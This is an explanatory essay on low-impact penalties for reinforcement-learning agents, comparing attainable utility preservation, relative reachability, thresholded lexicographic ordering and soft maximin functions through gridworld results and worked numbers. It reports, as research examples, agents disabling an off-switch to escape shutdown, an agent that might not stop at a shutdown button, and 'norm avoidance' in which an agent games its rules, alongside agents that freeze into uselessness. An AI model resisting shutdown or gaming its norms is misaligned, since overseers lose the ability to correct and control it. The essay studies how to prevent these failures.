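Increases in ability count as impact too, because Turner and colleagues want people to be able to switch the agent off. Escaping shutdown makes an agent better able to achieve almost anything, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it.

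They tested AUP in five small gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. The agent had up to 20 steps and earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused a particular side effect, they deducted 2 points from a performance score that the agent did not observe. By default, the agent had 30 auxiliary goals, which assigned random rewards between 0 and 1 to the possible states of the room, and λ was 0.67. In the table, the learning version of AUP compares the results of a single step, while the planning version uses a perfect model of the room to look nine steps ahead. Relative reachability is Krakovna and colleagues' penalty for losing access to possible states of the world.

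| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP, learning | AUP, planning | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | passes |

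When the weight λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The changes in its Q-values then add up to exactly the sum of the Q-values under inaction, so the ratio is 1 and the agent's net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. Small values of λ allowed side effects again when the agent had to avoid trapping the crate. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent acts effectively, which is the procedure that worried Armstrong and Levinstein.

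In the off-switch test, the agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and reaching the goal takes longer than that. The best outcome is therefore to leave the switch alone and not finish the task. The learning version left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. In that range it never reached a goal in the other rooms, so no single weight made it both accept shutdown and do its work elsewhere.

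The fault lies in comparing only one step. For example, suppose an agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and rewards lose 0.4% of their value per step. Disabling the off switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is based on a difference of 1. The planning version looks far enough ahead to include the shutdown, so it compares disabling the switch with being shut down, a difference of 250.

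The number of auxiliary goals mattered much less than the weight, and five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as support for their idea that being able to achieve one goal is correlated with being able to achieve others. The correlation is likely to be strong in a small room, where a trapped crate makes many of the possible states unreachable at once. Five random goals might not protect anything in a larger world, because a serious harm there might affect hardly any of them.

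### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues developed relative reachability because a simpler penalty, based on whether the agent can get back to a reference state, is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their measure considers every possible state of the world, works out how much harder each has become to reach, and averages the losses:

R = mean over all states of max(reachability under the baseline − reachability now, 0)

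In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, this penalty led it to choose the direction that left the box recoverable. The simpler penalty did not, because pushing the box either way made the starting state unreachable.

The average still levels off quickly. Suppose there are 100 vases, each whole or broken, and a state counts as reachable if the agent can get to it at all. Breaking one vase rules out every state in which it is whole, which is half of all states, so R is 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25, the third 0.125, and all 100 together come to just under 1. The penalty for breaking all 100 is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one, and the vases after the first few add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

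To set the penalty's strength, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score reflecting the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. The results therefore show that a suitable weight existed in these small worlds, but a designer who cannot write down those preferences would need another way to find it.

### Penalties based on whoever is worst off

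Taylor also describes a hybrid of her minimax rule that tolerates small losses in return for progress on a task u. The agent picks the policy that maximises

ε × E[u] + the minimum, over all v in V, of E[v]

where ε is a small positive number. Shutting down scores zero for every v, so a policy that makes some v worse beats shutting down only if its worst loss is smaller than ε times its gain on the task. If the task can gain at most 100 and ε is 0.01, no function in the set can lose more than 1 in expectation. Dividing everything by ε shows that this is a weighted penalty with μ = 1/ε and the largest loss as R, except that the agent also earns credit if every function gains.

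The limit applies to each function separately, so an agent with a thousand functions could impose a loss of nearly 1 on every one. It also applies to expected values, so a one in a thousand chance of losing 500 is within the limit.

Taylor wanted this agent to stop when people press a shutdown button, but she points out that it might not. Suppose it has lowered some of the functions in V while pursuing u, and then learns that u was the wrong task. Its best move may be to raise the functions that are now lowest instead of shutting down, which she says could be quite dangerous.

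In *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), the agent receives its own reward plus, when it finishes, a term for how well those who use the environment after it can do from the state it leaves behind. "Caring coefficients" set the weight of each part. The term for the others can be an average, the worst case among the possible futures, or the expected result for whichever agent ends up worst off.

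In one example, several agents want to play with a doll in turn. If the first agent considers the average outcome for the others, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it considers the worst case, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent has the shortest possible walk. A third version counts only losses compared with the starting state, so the agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

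A heavy weight on other people's welfare can make an agent interfere more, whereas a heavy weight on impact makes it do less. In another example, the shortest path to the exit crosses somebody's garden. With a coefficient of 0 for the garden's owner, the agent walks through, and with a coefficient of 1 it goes round. With a coefficient of 10 it loses 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path as well. Doing nothing doesn't score well here, because the third agent would then trample the garden.

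Giving even a small weight to another agent's rewards can greatly improve that agent's outcome. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues simulated a workshop where two agents had to share one key, and gave the first agent a weighted sum of both agents' rewards. With a coefficient below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key, scoring −24 while the second scored −123. Between that value and 1, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the second agent's to −33. Above 1, it let the second agent go first, which shifted the burden to itself but left the total at −58.

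The approach can cause its own form of paralysis. The agent receives the term for the others only when it finishes, so if that term is negative, it may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the agent can always finish, every step gives it a negative reward, and future rewards count as much as present ones. The negative rewards from an endless delay would then add up to more than any finite penalty.

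The rule for the worst-off agent multiplies each agent's expected result by its coefficient before taking the minimum. When results are positive, this can give an agent with a higher coefficient less protection. For example, if two agents each expect +5 and have coefficients of 1 and 2, their weighted results are 5 and 10, so the rule protects the agent with the lower coefficient. When results are negative, a higher coefficient gives an agent more protection, as intended.

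### Penalties for breaking rules

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) attaches penalties to explicit rules instead of measuring impact in general. Its main example is a simulated self-driving car. Rolling past a stop sign costs 2 points, and exceeding the speed limit by 20 mph or more costs 3. The program adds up the points for every rule broken at every step of a plan. It compares only plans that reach the destination, so staying parked isn't an option, however many rules there are.

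An operator chooses whether the car should prioritise saving time or avoiding penalties. On one route, the car in emergency mode took 30 units of time and collected 15 penalty points. In non-emergency mode, it took 67 units and broke no rules.

Tummala and Inclezan did not want the car to trade human safety for speed in either mode. They raised the penalty for endangering pedestrians or children near a school bus to 50 points, and then excluded every plan that would incur it. Penalties are added together, so without the exclusion, a plan whose only offence was endangering a pedestrian would have a lower total than one with seventeen 3-point offences, which add up to 51.

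In one emergency test, the car drove at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone but stopped for people crossing the road. An older program that looked only for the shortest plan drove on without stopping. Excluding plans that endanger people can bring back a kind of paralysis, because if every route endangers somebody, the car has no plan left. For such dilemmas, Tummala and Inclezan suggest that operators replace the exclusion with an instruction to minimise harm.

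### Can an impact measure do without human values?

Tummala and Inclezan expect experts to set the penalties, whereas Turner and others hoped to define impact without saying what people care about. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an impact measure can be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work. One of his examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, its victory would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores human values would give AlphaGo the same score in that world as in ours, so it would have to forbid AlphaGo in both to be safe.

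A measure that is neutral between all values has to protect every objective that anyone could have, including opposite pairs such as Taylor's v and −v, so maximin permits almost nothing. A weighted penalty can still permit useful actions, but only by accepting some impact, and it can't distinguish impact that people mind from impact that they don't.

Shah's argument was partly a response to an earlier version of AUP, in which Turner measured impact in units of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. If the reference action had no measurable impact, every action received a penalty of 1.01. The task score was at most 1, so the agent did nothing. Shah observed that a penalty that always equals 1.01 would meet all but one of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure, because the criteria didn't include usefulness.

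Turner replied that AUP indirectly takes some account of human values. If people switch off agents whose behaviour they dislike, that behaviour affects what the agent can achieve later, so AUP penalises it. Shah answered that the measure then depends on human values. He also thought that almost any action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, so AUP would penalise almost everything. Turner conceded that this might be true. Shah said that he had not proved his claim and that his argument was not strong enough to convince everyone.

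Krakovna largely agrees with him. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan asked how steering a hurricane into a major city differs from other effects on the climate, other than that people care about the city. She answered that an impact measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful in the intended way. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* also suggests that low-impact agents may be much harder to put to useful work.

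The gridworld results are some evidence against Shah's view. AUP's random goals contained no information about crates or people, yet the agent avoided harming them while doing most of its tasks. But those rooms held only a few objects, and the harms the experimenters chose also changed what the agent could do next. In Filan's example, by contrast, a hurricane that stays out at sea might change as much of the physical world as one that hits the city.

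## Thresholds and priority orders

Under a weighted penalty, an agent can cause more harm whenever the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A threshold instead lets the agent cause a set amount of harm without penalty, and makes avoiding any harm beyond that amount more important than the task. Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) builds such thresholds into a priority order. It lets an agent act despite small harms, but the agent may still do nothing if the threshold is too strict or if it overestimates the harm.

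### How a threshold works

Suppose an agent has one safety score, S(a), and one task score, P(a), for each action a, and the designer sets a threshold T for safety. The agent chooses in two steps:

1. It replaces each safety score with the smaller of S(a) and T, and keeps the actions for which this number is highest.
2. Among those actions, it picks the one with the highest P(a).

All actions with a safety score of T or better tie in the first step, so the agent chooses the one with the best task score. If no action reaches T, the agent takes the safest one. This version is called TLO-A, with the A standing for "alignment", because only the safety score has a threshold.

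For the robot in the hall, let the safety score be the sum of its scores on the vase and the papers. That gives −4 for running, −3 for walking, −2 for the study route and 0 for standing still.

| Threshold | Options that reach it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | standing still | stands still |
| −2 | standing still, study route | study route |
| −3 | standing still, study route, walking | study route |
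| −4 | all four | runs |

The task score, however high, does not affect which actions pass the threshold. The agent may also do as much harm as the threshold allows for a tiny gain in task score. With a threshold of −2, it prefers a route that scores 6 on the task and −2 on safety to a harmless route that scores 5.99 on the task.

If the threshold is zero and the safety score is never positive, TLO-A is the same as an ordinary lexicographic ordering with safety first. Skalse et al. use that ordering, so the designer doesn't have to guess how much safety the agent can achieve. But when inaction scores zero, an agent using this ordering acts only if it finds a harmless action, as a leximin agent does.

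*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for preferring TLO to a weighted sum. People often care about quantities that are hard to compare, such as money, time and carbon emissions, so they may find it easier to rank these and set limits than to choose exchange rates between them. A weighted sum also cannot select every Pareto-optimal option. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves one objective without making another worse.

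For example, suppose an agent can gain 10 on the task with a harm of 10, gain 4 with a harm of 5, or do nothing. An agent that maximises a weighted sum takes the first option if the weight on harm is below 1 and does nothing if it is above 1. No weight selects the middle option, but a threshold that allows a harm of up to 5 does. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that as a designer slowly lowered the weight, the agent might jump straight from inaction to a dangerous plan. The threshold avoids that jump in this example.

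### Thresholds on every objective

The designer can also set a threshold for the task. Smith and colleagues describe a complete version of TLO in which the agent first tries to bring every objective up to its threshold, then maximises the unthresholded scores. They call it a "discretely-stepped" approximation of maximin.

Suppose every objective has the same threshold T. An action reaches all the thresholds exactly when its lowest score is at least T. The agent therefore judges actions by their lowest scores, as maximin does, but only sorts them into passes and failures. If the designer raised T until only one action passed, that action would be maximin's choice. With a lower T, several actions may pass, and the agent can choose between them on other grounds.

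A threshold on the task can also count against inaction. Suppose the owner wants the robot to score at least 4 on delivery, −1 on the vase and −2 on the papers. Only the study route meets all three thresholds; standing still fails on delivery. If the owner tightens the threshold for the papers to −1, no option meets all three, and the priority order decides. The robot stands still if the order is papers, vase, delivery, and walks through the hall if the order is delivery, papers, vase.

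### A safety reward based on changes of state

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested several rules based on lexicographic ordering and compared the resulting agents with an ordinary single-objective Q-learning agent. They measured the behaviour the designers really wanted with a separate performance score that the agents never saw.

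Their safety reward comes directly from the state of the environment. Each state has a number called its potential, and the agent's reward is the change in that number:

safety reward = potential after the step − potential before the step

When the agent adds up these rewards, the potentials of the states in between cancel, so the total is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start.

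In Doors, one of the test environments, the agent can reach its goal in 6 moves by going through doors and leaving them open, in 8 if it closes them behind it, or in 10 by taking a corridor. The hidden score includes a penalty of 10 for leaving a door open, so the designers want the 8-move route. The potential is 0 when all the doors are closed and −1 otherwise. The agent loses a point when it opens a door and regains it by closing the door, so the 8-move route and the corridor both have a safety total of zero. The agent then chooses the 8-move route for its higher task score. If the agent instead lost a point for every step with a door open, the 8-move route would have a safety total below zero, and an agent that put safety first would take the corridor.

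The cancellation also reduces what the agent has to remember. A threshold should apply to the total harm, including harm already done. Suppose the threshold is zero and the agent has just walked through an open door. If it counts only future rewards, leaving the door open scores 0 and closing it scores +1. Both scores meet the threshold, so it leaves the door open to save time. If it also counts the point it has already lost, leaving the door open scores −1 and closing it scores 0, so it closes the door. With other penalties, the agent might need a record of past losses, but here it can calculate its running total from the current state. Vamplew and colleagues list this simpler state space among the benefits of their method.

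They also want a reward that works for any task without a person specifying it. Such a reward can still miss differences that people care about. In another environment, Sokoban, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it down into a corner is irreversible, while pushing it to the left takes more moves but can be undone. The potential is −1 whenever the box is out of its original place, so both pushes get the same penalty. The safety score is higher for the reversible push only if the agent later puts the box back.

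### The BreakableBottles task

The paralysis appeared in a task called BreakableBottles. The agent moves along a row of five squares, with a supply of bottles at one end and a destination at the other. It must deliver two bottles and can carry one or two at a time. It gains 25 points for each delivery and loses one point for each time step.

While the agent carries two bottles, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three squares in between. A dropped bottle breaks and stays on the floor, which lowers the potential from 0 to −1. The hidden score deducts 50 points for every bottle on the floor at the end. In a companion task, UnbreakableBottles, the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.

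Carrying both bottles at once saves 8 moves, but the chance of dropping one on a direct walk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. After a drop, the agent needs 9 more steps to fetch and deliver another bottle. On the task reward alone, carrying both is therefore better by about 5.6 points on average. But carrying both also incurs an average hidden penalty of about 13.6 points for broken bottles, so the designers want the agent to carry one at a time.

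During training, however, the agent also tries actions that it doesn't currently rate highest, and sometimes picks up a second bottle. It can't put the bottle down again. In the public version of the task, Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles*, its only actions are moving left, moving right and picking up a bottle. To finish, it now has to walk with both bottles and may drop one.

Suppose the safety threshold is −0.1. Walking to the destination has an expected safety score of −0.27, while staying beside the supply scores 0. Only staying reaches the threshold, so the agent stays. It loses a point on the task at every time step, but it never compares task scores because staying already ranks higher on safety.

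Exploration can make the walk look even riskier. If the agent wastes two moves on the middle squares while carrying both bottles, the chance of a drop rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A threshold of −0.3 would permit the direct walk but not the wandering one. An agent whose estimates include its own exploratory moves could therefore reject a walk that the threshold would otherwise permit.

Vamplew and colleagues found that agents using thresholded rules could learn to balance safety and the task, but sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of missing the safety threshold was too high. When Smith and colleagues repeated the task with 5,000 training episodes, TLO-A's task score levelled off around episode 2,000 in some runs and recovered only around episode 4,000. By then the agent was exploring less and no longer got into the state that paralysed it. After training, TLO-A performed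 optimally in BreakableBottles, UnbreakableBottles, Sokoban and Doors.

The paralysis was therefore temporary in these tests. The agent had learned to avoid holding two bottles, but it may not have learned what to do when it holds them. If somebody handed a trained agent a second bottle, it might stop again.

### Small errors in Q-values

Vamplew and colleagues also found that agents using non-linear rules such as TLO can behave badly when their Q-values are noisy. This problem had not been reported before, and it affects multi-objective learning in general.

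When an agent maximises a weighted sum, small estimation errors can only make its choice slightly worse. If its estimate of each total is wrong by at most 0.01, the action it picks is at most 0.02 worse than the best one. A lexicographic ordering gives no such guarantee. Suppose two routes are both perfectly safe, but after noisy training the agent estimates their safety at −0.001 and −0.002. If safety ranks first, the agent takes the first route even if the second is far better for the task.

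A threshold of −0.1 solves this problem, because both routes pass. But it creates the same problem for actions whose true scores are close to −0.1, because a small error determines whether the agent considers them.

The agent may also not get a chance to correct the error. Suppose the threshold in the bottles task is −0.3, and the agent correctly estimates the safety of the direct walk at −0.27. After each trip, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. If it drops a bottle on the next trip, the estimate falls to about −0.34, which is below the threshold. Two safe trips would raise it to −0.28, but the agent no longer chooses the direct walk, so it has to wait until it happens to explore that action again.

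An agent that underestimates a danger tends to correct its error, because it takes the action and sees the result, though it may break some bottles in the process. Mistaken vetoes can last longer than mistaken permissions because the agent never sees the result of an action it vetoes, and this pushes it towards inaction.

### Setting many thresholds

With many objectives, even rare errors add up. Suppose an agent has 50 thresholds, and each has a 0.02 probability of wrongly blocking a given safe action, independently of the others. The probability that at least one blocks the action is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64.

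An agent with several safe actions is less likely to end up doing nothing. If it has ten, and the errors are also independent across actions, it has only about a 1% chance of rejecting all ten. With 200 thresholds, that chance rises to about 84%. These mistaken rejections add to the cases in which every available action really does harm something.

To keep the chance of a mistaken veto at 5% with 50 thresholds, each threshold could have an error rate of only about 0.1%. The designer could loosen the thresholds to achieve this, but the agent could then do more real harm. Suppose a harmless action scores 0 on every objective, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of about −0.21 gives an error rate of 2%, and a threshold of about −0.31 gives 0.1%. Across 50 objectives, this change raises the total harm allowed from about 10 points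 to about 15.

The designer also has to find suitable thresholds, and Smith and colleagues point out that this may be impossible in advance. They doubt that people's values work this way, giving an objective high priority up to a certain level and none above it.

Testing the thresholds one at a time may not help much, because loosening one has no effect while another still blocks the action. Testing every combination is infeasible, since 50 thresholds with three possible settings each give about 7 × 10²³ combinations.

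In the discussion of *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important…*, an online essay that Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert wrote, one of the three says that a lexicographic priority order also becomes unwieldy with many objectives. This commenter proposes just two groups, with safety objectives first and performance objectives second. The agent would weigh objectives against one another within each group, but gains in performance could not make up for a loss of safety.

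Grouping the penalised safety objectives leaves the designer with only one ranking to make. It doesn't prevent paralysis by itself, because inaction still gets the best possible score on the group. The agent would also need a threshold for the whole group. The designer would then set one threshold instead of 50, but would again have to decide how to combine many harms into one number.

### Norms before goals

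In the dissertation *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) tries to reduce the number of rules that apply at any one time. Alcaraz proposes a learning agent with a set of advisers, building on an earlier agent by Neufeld that tries to maximise its task reward but puts obeying norms first.

The advisers are programs that represent the views of stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. They exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For example, a norm against stopping on the road might not apply in an emergency. If the advisers suspend a norm, it no longer restricts how the agent does its task, so an agent with many norms may have to obey only a few at a given moment.

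Alcaraz says that this kind of reasoning often struggles when the environment is large and uncertain and the agent cannot avoid breaking a rule. Exceptions also create a risk that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms in a way its designer did not intend. For example, if a car may speed only while it carries a patient, it could learn to pick up a patient in order to speed.

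### Putting the task first

The designer can also reverse the order and put the task before safety. If the order were strict, the agent would accept any amount of harm for the slightest gain on the task. The usual remedy is slack, an allowed loss on a higher-ranked objective. In lexicographic learning, as Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024) describe it, the agent finds the policies that do "reasonably well" on one objective, then picks from those the ones that do reasonably well on the next.

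Let P* be the best task score the agent can achieve, and let δ be the slack. The agent keeps every policy with a task score of at least P* − δ and chooses the least harmful of them. For the robot, P* is 9, the score for running.

| Slack | Options within the slack | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| less than 3 | running | runs |
| 3 to less than 5 | running, study route | study route |
| 5 to less than 9 | running, study route, walking | study route |
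| 9 or more | all four | stands still |

Because inaction scores zero on the task, the agent can choose it only if the slack is at least P*. This is true however many penalised objectives the agent has, so with a smaller slack, adding more of them can't make it do nothing. But nothing limits the harm. If every route within the slack breaks the vase, the robot breaks it. TLO-A limits the harm where it can but doesn't guarantee any level of task performance.

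The guarantee against inaction also depends on applying the slack to the whole task. Suppose the agent instead gets a slack of 1 point at every decision. In the bottles task, the agent loses 1 point by waiting one step and then going straight to the destination. An agent holding two bottles can therefore wait without exceeding its slack, and waiting is safer than walking. At the next step it faces the same choice and waits again, so it never delivers the bottles.

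## Soft maximin functions

With a threshold, harm just inside the limit carries no penalty, while slightly more harm rules the action out. A soft maximin function replaces this jump with a curve. Each further point of loss on an objective lowers the overall score by more than the last, and each further point of gain raises it by less.

In their 2021 workshop paper, Smith and colleagues describe the method in three steps. The agent multiplies each score by a scaling factor for that objective, passes the result through a concave function f, and adds up the results:

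value(a) = f(c₁Q₁(a)) + f(c₂Q₂(a)) + … + f(cₙQₙ(a))

A function is concave if its slope never increases as its input grows. Averaging instead of summing makes no difference here, because it divides the task gain and the losses by the same number.

Smith and colleagues hoped that combining an ordinary sum with a strong penalty for bad scores would let an agent with dozens of objectives act more often than maximin does, without much more risk. They also saw a fixed curve as a compromise between a plain sum, which they thought too simple, and a system that learns how to combine people's preferences, which might need an impractical amount of data.

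### The transform functions

Matthias Rolf introduced multi-objective reward exponentials (MORE) in 2020. The function is

f(x) = −exp(−x)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The slope of the curve acts as a weight that changes with the score. If an objective stands at −3, a small improvement on it counts about 20 times as much as the same improvement on an objective at zero. At +3 it counts about a twentieth as much. As Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, explain, the least satisfied objective gets priority at any given moment.

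A designer can also give some objectives a fixed priority over others. In *Priority-objective reinforcement learning*, Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021) added a constant to MORE, which the agent subtracts from an objective's score before applying the exponential. This creates an artificial deficit. In one set-up, a simulated agent had to look after its energy and physical health while exploring out of curiosity. The constants were 5 for both energy and health, and 0 for curiosity. Subtracting 5 multiplies an objective's term by exp(5), or about 148, so curiosity matters little until the other two scores are well above zero.

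Smith and colleagues wanted functions that make an agent loss averse, meaning that it cares more about losses than about equal gains. The agent should still respond to gains, because otherwise it has no practical use, and it should avoid a very bad result on any objective. With most of their functions, the designer need not decide in advance which objective matters most, because whichever one falls far below zero takes priority. They compare this to the way animals seek whatever resource they need most. They also wanted a method that could eventually handle many objectives.

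Their principle that losses should stay negative and gains positive rules out MORE, which turns a score of 0 into −1. All four of their own functions leave 0 at 0:

- Exponential loss aversion (ELA): f(x) = 1 − exp(−x)
- Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA): f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise
- Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA): f(x) = x + 1 − exp(−x)
- Squared error based alignment (SEBA): f(x) = x for the task, and f(x) = −x² for a penalised objective

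| Score | −3 | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | −20.1 | −2.72 | −1.11 | −0.37 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| ELA | −19.1 | −1.72 | −0.105 | 0.63 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| SFELLA | −19.1 | −1.72 | −0.105 | 0.69 | 2.40 | 4.62 |
| LELA | −22.1 | −2.72 | −0.205 | 1.63 | 11.0 | 101 |
| SEBA | −9 | −1 | −0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

ELA is MORE plus 1 for each objective, so the two always lead to the same choice of action. Their weakness is that further gains soon add almost nothing, so a task score of 100 is worth hardly more than a score of 10. SFELLA treats losses exactly as ELA does but uses a logarithm for gains, which grows slowly and has no upper limit. LELA's slope never falls below 1, so each further point of gain raises its value by at least 1.

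SEBA is the only one of these functions that treats the task differently from the other objectives. It keeps the task score linear, so adding the same amount to every action's task score doesn't change which action the agent chooses, and the designer doesn't have to define a zero for the task. The designer does have to define a zero for the penalised objectives, and their scores must never be positive. In the Doors task, for example, an agent gains a safety point by closing an open door. SEBA would square that +1 and make it negative, penalising the agent for repairing the disturbance.

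SEBA also penalises small harms less than a plain sum would, since squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller. A loss of 0.1, for example, counts as only 0.01. Only losses above 1 are penalised more heavily than in a plain sum.

For the robot in the hall, SEBA gives the study route a score of 6 − 0 − 4 = 2 and each hall route −1, so the robot takes the study route and brings the tea. Under the other three functions, the study route also scores higher than the hall routes, but standing still scores higher than all of them. The study route's total is −1.4 under LELA, −4.4 under SFELLA and −5.4 under ELA. Even with only two things to protect, the robot already stands still under three of the four functions designed to soften maximin.

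### Between a plain sum and maximin

MORE has an exact relation to maximin, through a formula called the smooth minimum:

smooth minimum = −ln(exp(−x₁) + exp(−x₂) + … + exp(−xₙ))

MORE is the negative of the same sum of exponentials, without the logarithm. Taking a logarithm preserves the order of positive numbers, so the action with the smallest sum scores highest under both formulas. Al-Husaini and Rolf accordingly describe MORE as corresponding to a "softmin" function.

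The result is close to the minimum because the lowest score produces by far the largest exponential. The study route's scores of −2, 0 and 6 give exponentials of 7.39, 1 and 0.002, which sum to about 8.39. The smooth minimum is −ln(8.39), or −2.13, close to the true minimum of −2.

We can multiply every score by a positive constant k before taking the exponentials, then divide the final result by k to restore the units. The sum of the n exponentials is between one and n times its largest term, so the smooth minimum lies between the lowest score and the lowest score minus ln(n)/k. As k grows, ln(n)/k shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches maximin. If two actions have the same lowest score, the rule ranks them by their second-lowest scores when k is large enough, as leximin does.

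When k is close to zero, exp(−kx) is close to 1 − kx, so the robot ranks the options as it would by a plain sum. Changing k therefore moves the robot between the plain sum and maximin. The table gives the sum of exponentials for each option, and the robot chooses the option with the lowest sum.

| k | Run | Walk | Study route | Stand still | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.954 | 2.991 | 2.962 | 3 | runs |
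| 0.1 | 2.862 | 2.997 | 2.770 | 3 | study route |
| 1 | 22.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 3 | stands still |

The constant k has the same effect as the scaling factors in Smith and colleagues' formula when those factors are all equal. Smith and colleagues set every factor to 1 in their tests and suggested that a person could choose the factors or the agent could learn them.

### One gain against many small losses

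To see how well these functions handle many objectives, suppose an action gains g on the task and loses 0.1 on each of n penalised objectives, while inaction scores zero on everything. An agent that maximises the plain sum acts if g is greater than 0.1n.

Under SFELLA, each loss of 0.1 costs exp(0.1) − 1, or about 0.105, which is hardly more than in a plain sum. The difference comes from the gain, which SFELLA reduces to ln(1 + g). The agent acts only if

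ln(1 + g) > 0.105n

To satisfy this, g has to grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Each additional objective multiplies 1 + g by about 1.11, so the required gain roughly doubles with every seven objectives added.

ELA penalises losses by the same amount, but the gain can never be worth more than 1. Nine losses of 0.1 carry a total penalty of 0.95, which a gain of about 2.9 can still outweigh. With ten or more such losses, the penalty is at least 1.05, and no gain can outweigh it.

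The middle columns below give the value that the gain g must exceed. The last column gives the number of objectives at which a gain of 50 is no longer enough. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points in two of Smith and colleagues' simulated tasks.

| Rule | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | A gain of 50 is no longer enough at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBA | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5,000 objectives |
| Plain sum | 1 | 5 | 10 | 500 objectives |
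| LELA | 1.3 | 9.3 | 19.5 | 249 objectives |
| SFELLA | 1.9 | 191 | 37,000 | 38 objectives |
| ELA or MORE | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | 10 objectives |
| Maximin | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | 1 objective |

A bounded function therefore brings back the paralysis it was meant to prevent, while an unbounded one lets the agent handle more objectives before the paralysis sets in. SFELLA does not raise that number far. The agent can act with ten objectives, but with 50 the task must be worth 38 times as much as a plain sum would require, and Smith and colleagues gave "dozens of objectives" as the reason for softening maximin. If the task's score has an upper limit, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommend for low-impact agents, there is a definite number of objectives at which an agent using SFELLA stops acting.

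Making every score smaller raises the number of objectives at which no gain can outweigh the losses, but it doesn't remove that limit. If the agent divides all its scores by 10 before applying ELA, each loss subtracts about 0.01, and the limit becomes 100 objectives instead of 10.

SEBA's good result depends on the losses being small. If each loss were 2 instead of 0.1, SEBA would require a gain of more than 40 with ten objectives, twice as much as a plain sum would.

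The example also assumes that the action improves nothing except the task. With signed objectives, gains can partly cancel losses. Suppose that, apart from the task, the action raises 50 objectives by 0.1 and lowers another 50 by 0.1. An agent using SFELLA then needs a task gain of about 0.64 to act, compared with 37,000 when all 100 objectives lose. But a loss always lowers the score slightly more than an equal gain raises it, and the difference adds up. With 100 objectives on each side, an agent using ELA refuses the action whatever the task gain, even though the other gains and losses sum to zero. An agent using SFELLA still accepts it for a task gain of about 1.7.

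### Negative utility monsters

Ben Smith has raised a related worry about his own approach, which is that a particularly bad result on one measure can effectively rule out an action. He calls such measures negative utility monsters, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more enjoyment out of resources than anyone else that a rule maximising total happiness would give it everything. A concave function protects against Nozick's monster, because an enormous gain on one objective counts for little, but it exaggerates the negative kind.

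If such monsters occur at random among the objectives, a longer list contains more of them. Smith concludes that avoiding downsides could increasingly dominate the agent's choices.

His argument concerns a few large losses, whereas the example above had many small ones. Large losses become a problem with fewer objectives. Under SFELLA, a single loss of 1 needs a task gain of about 4.6 to outweigh it, a loss of 2 needs about 594, and a loss of 3 needs about 194 million. Under ELA, if only the task gains, no gain can outweigh a loss above 0.69. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of costing 3 points on each objective, independently of the others, and the agent can tell in advance which objectives will suffer. The chance of at least one such loss is about 10% with 10 objectives, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300.

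Designers want some of these vetoes. If −3 stands for a serious injury, an agent should refuse to cause one to speed up a delivery. A veto is more worrying if the −3 is an error or stands for something trivial on a badly chosen scale, and a longer list of objectives gives more opportunities for both.

### Transforming rewards or Q-values

The agent can apply the function to each reward as it arrives and learn from the transformed rewards, or it can learn ordinary Q-values and apply the function to those when it chooses an action. Smith and colleagues note that their formula works for both, and they applied it to Q-values in their tests.

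In an online discussion, one of the three researchers said that transforming the rewards makes the agent more risk-averse and fairer to individual time steps, because the exponential is applied before good moments can average out bad ones. The researcher added that it also slows the agent's learning, and that both approaches need more research.

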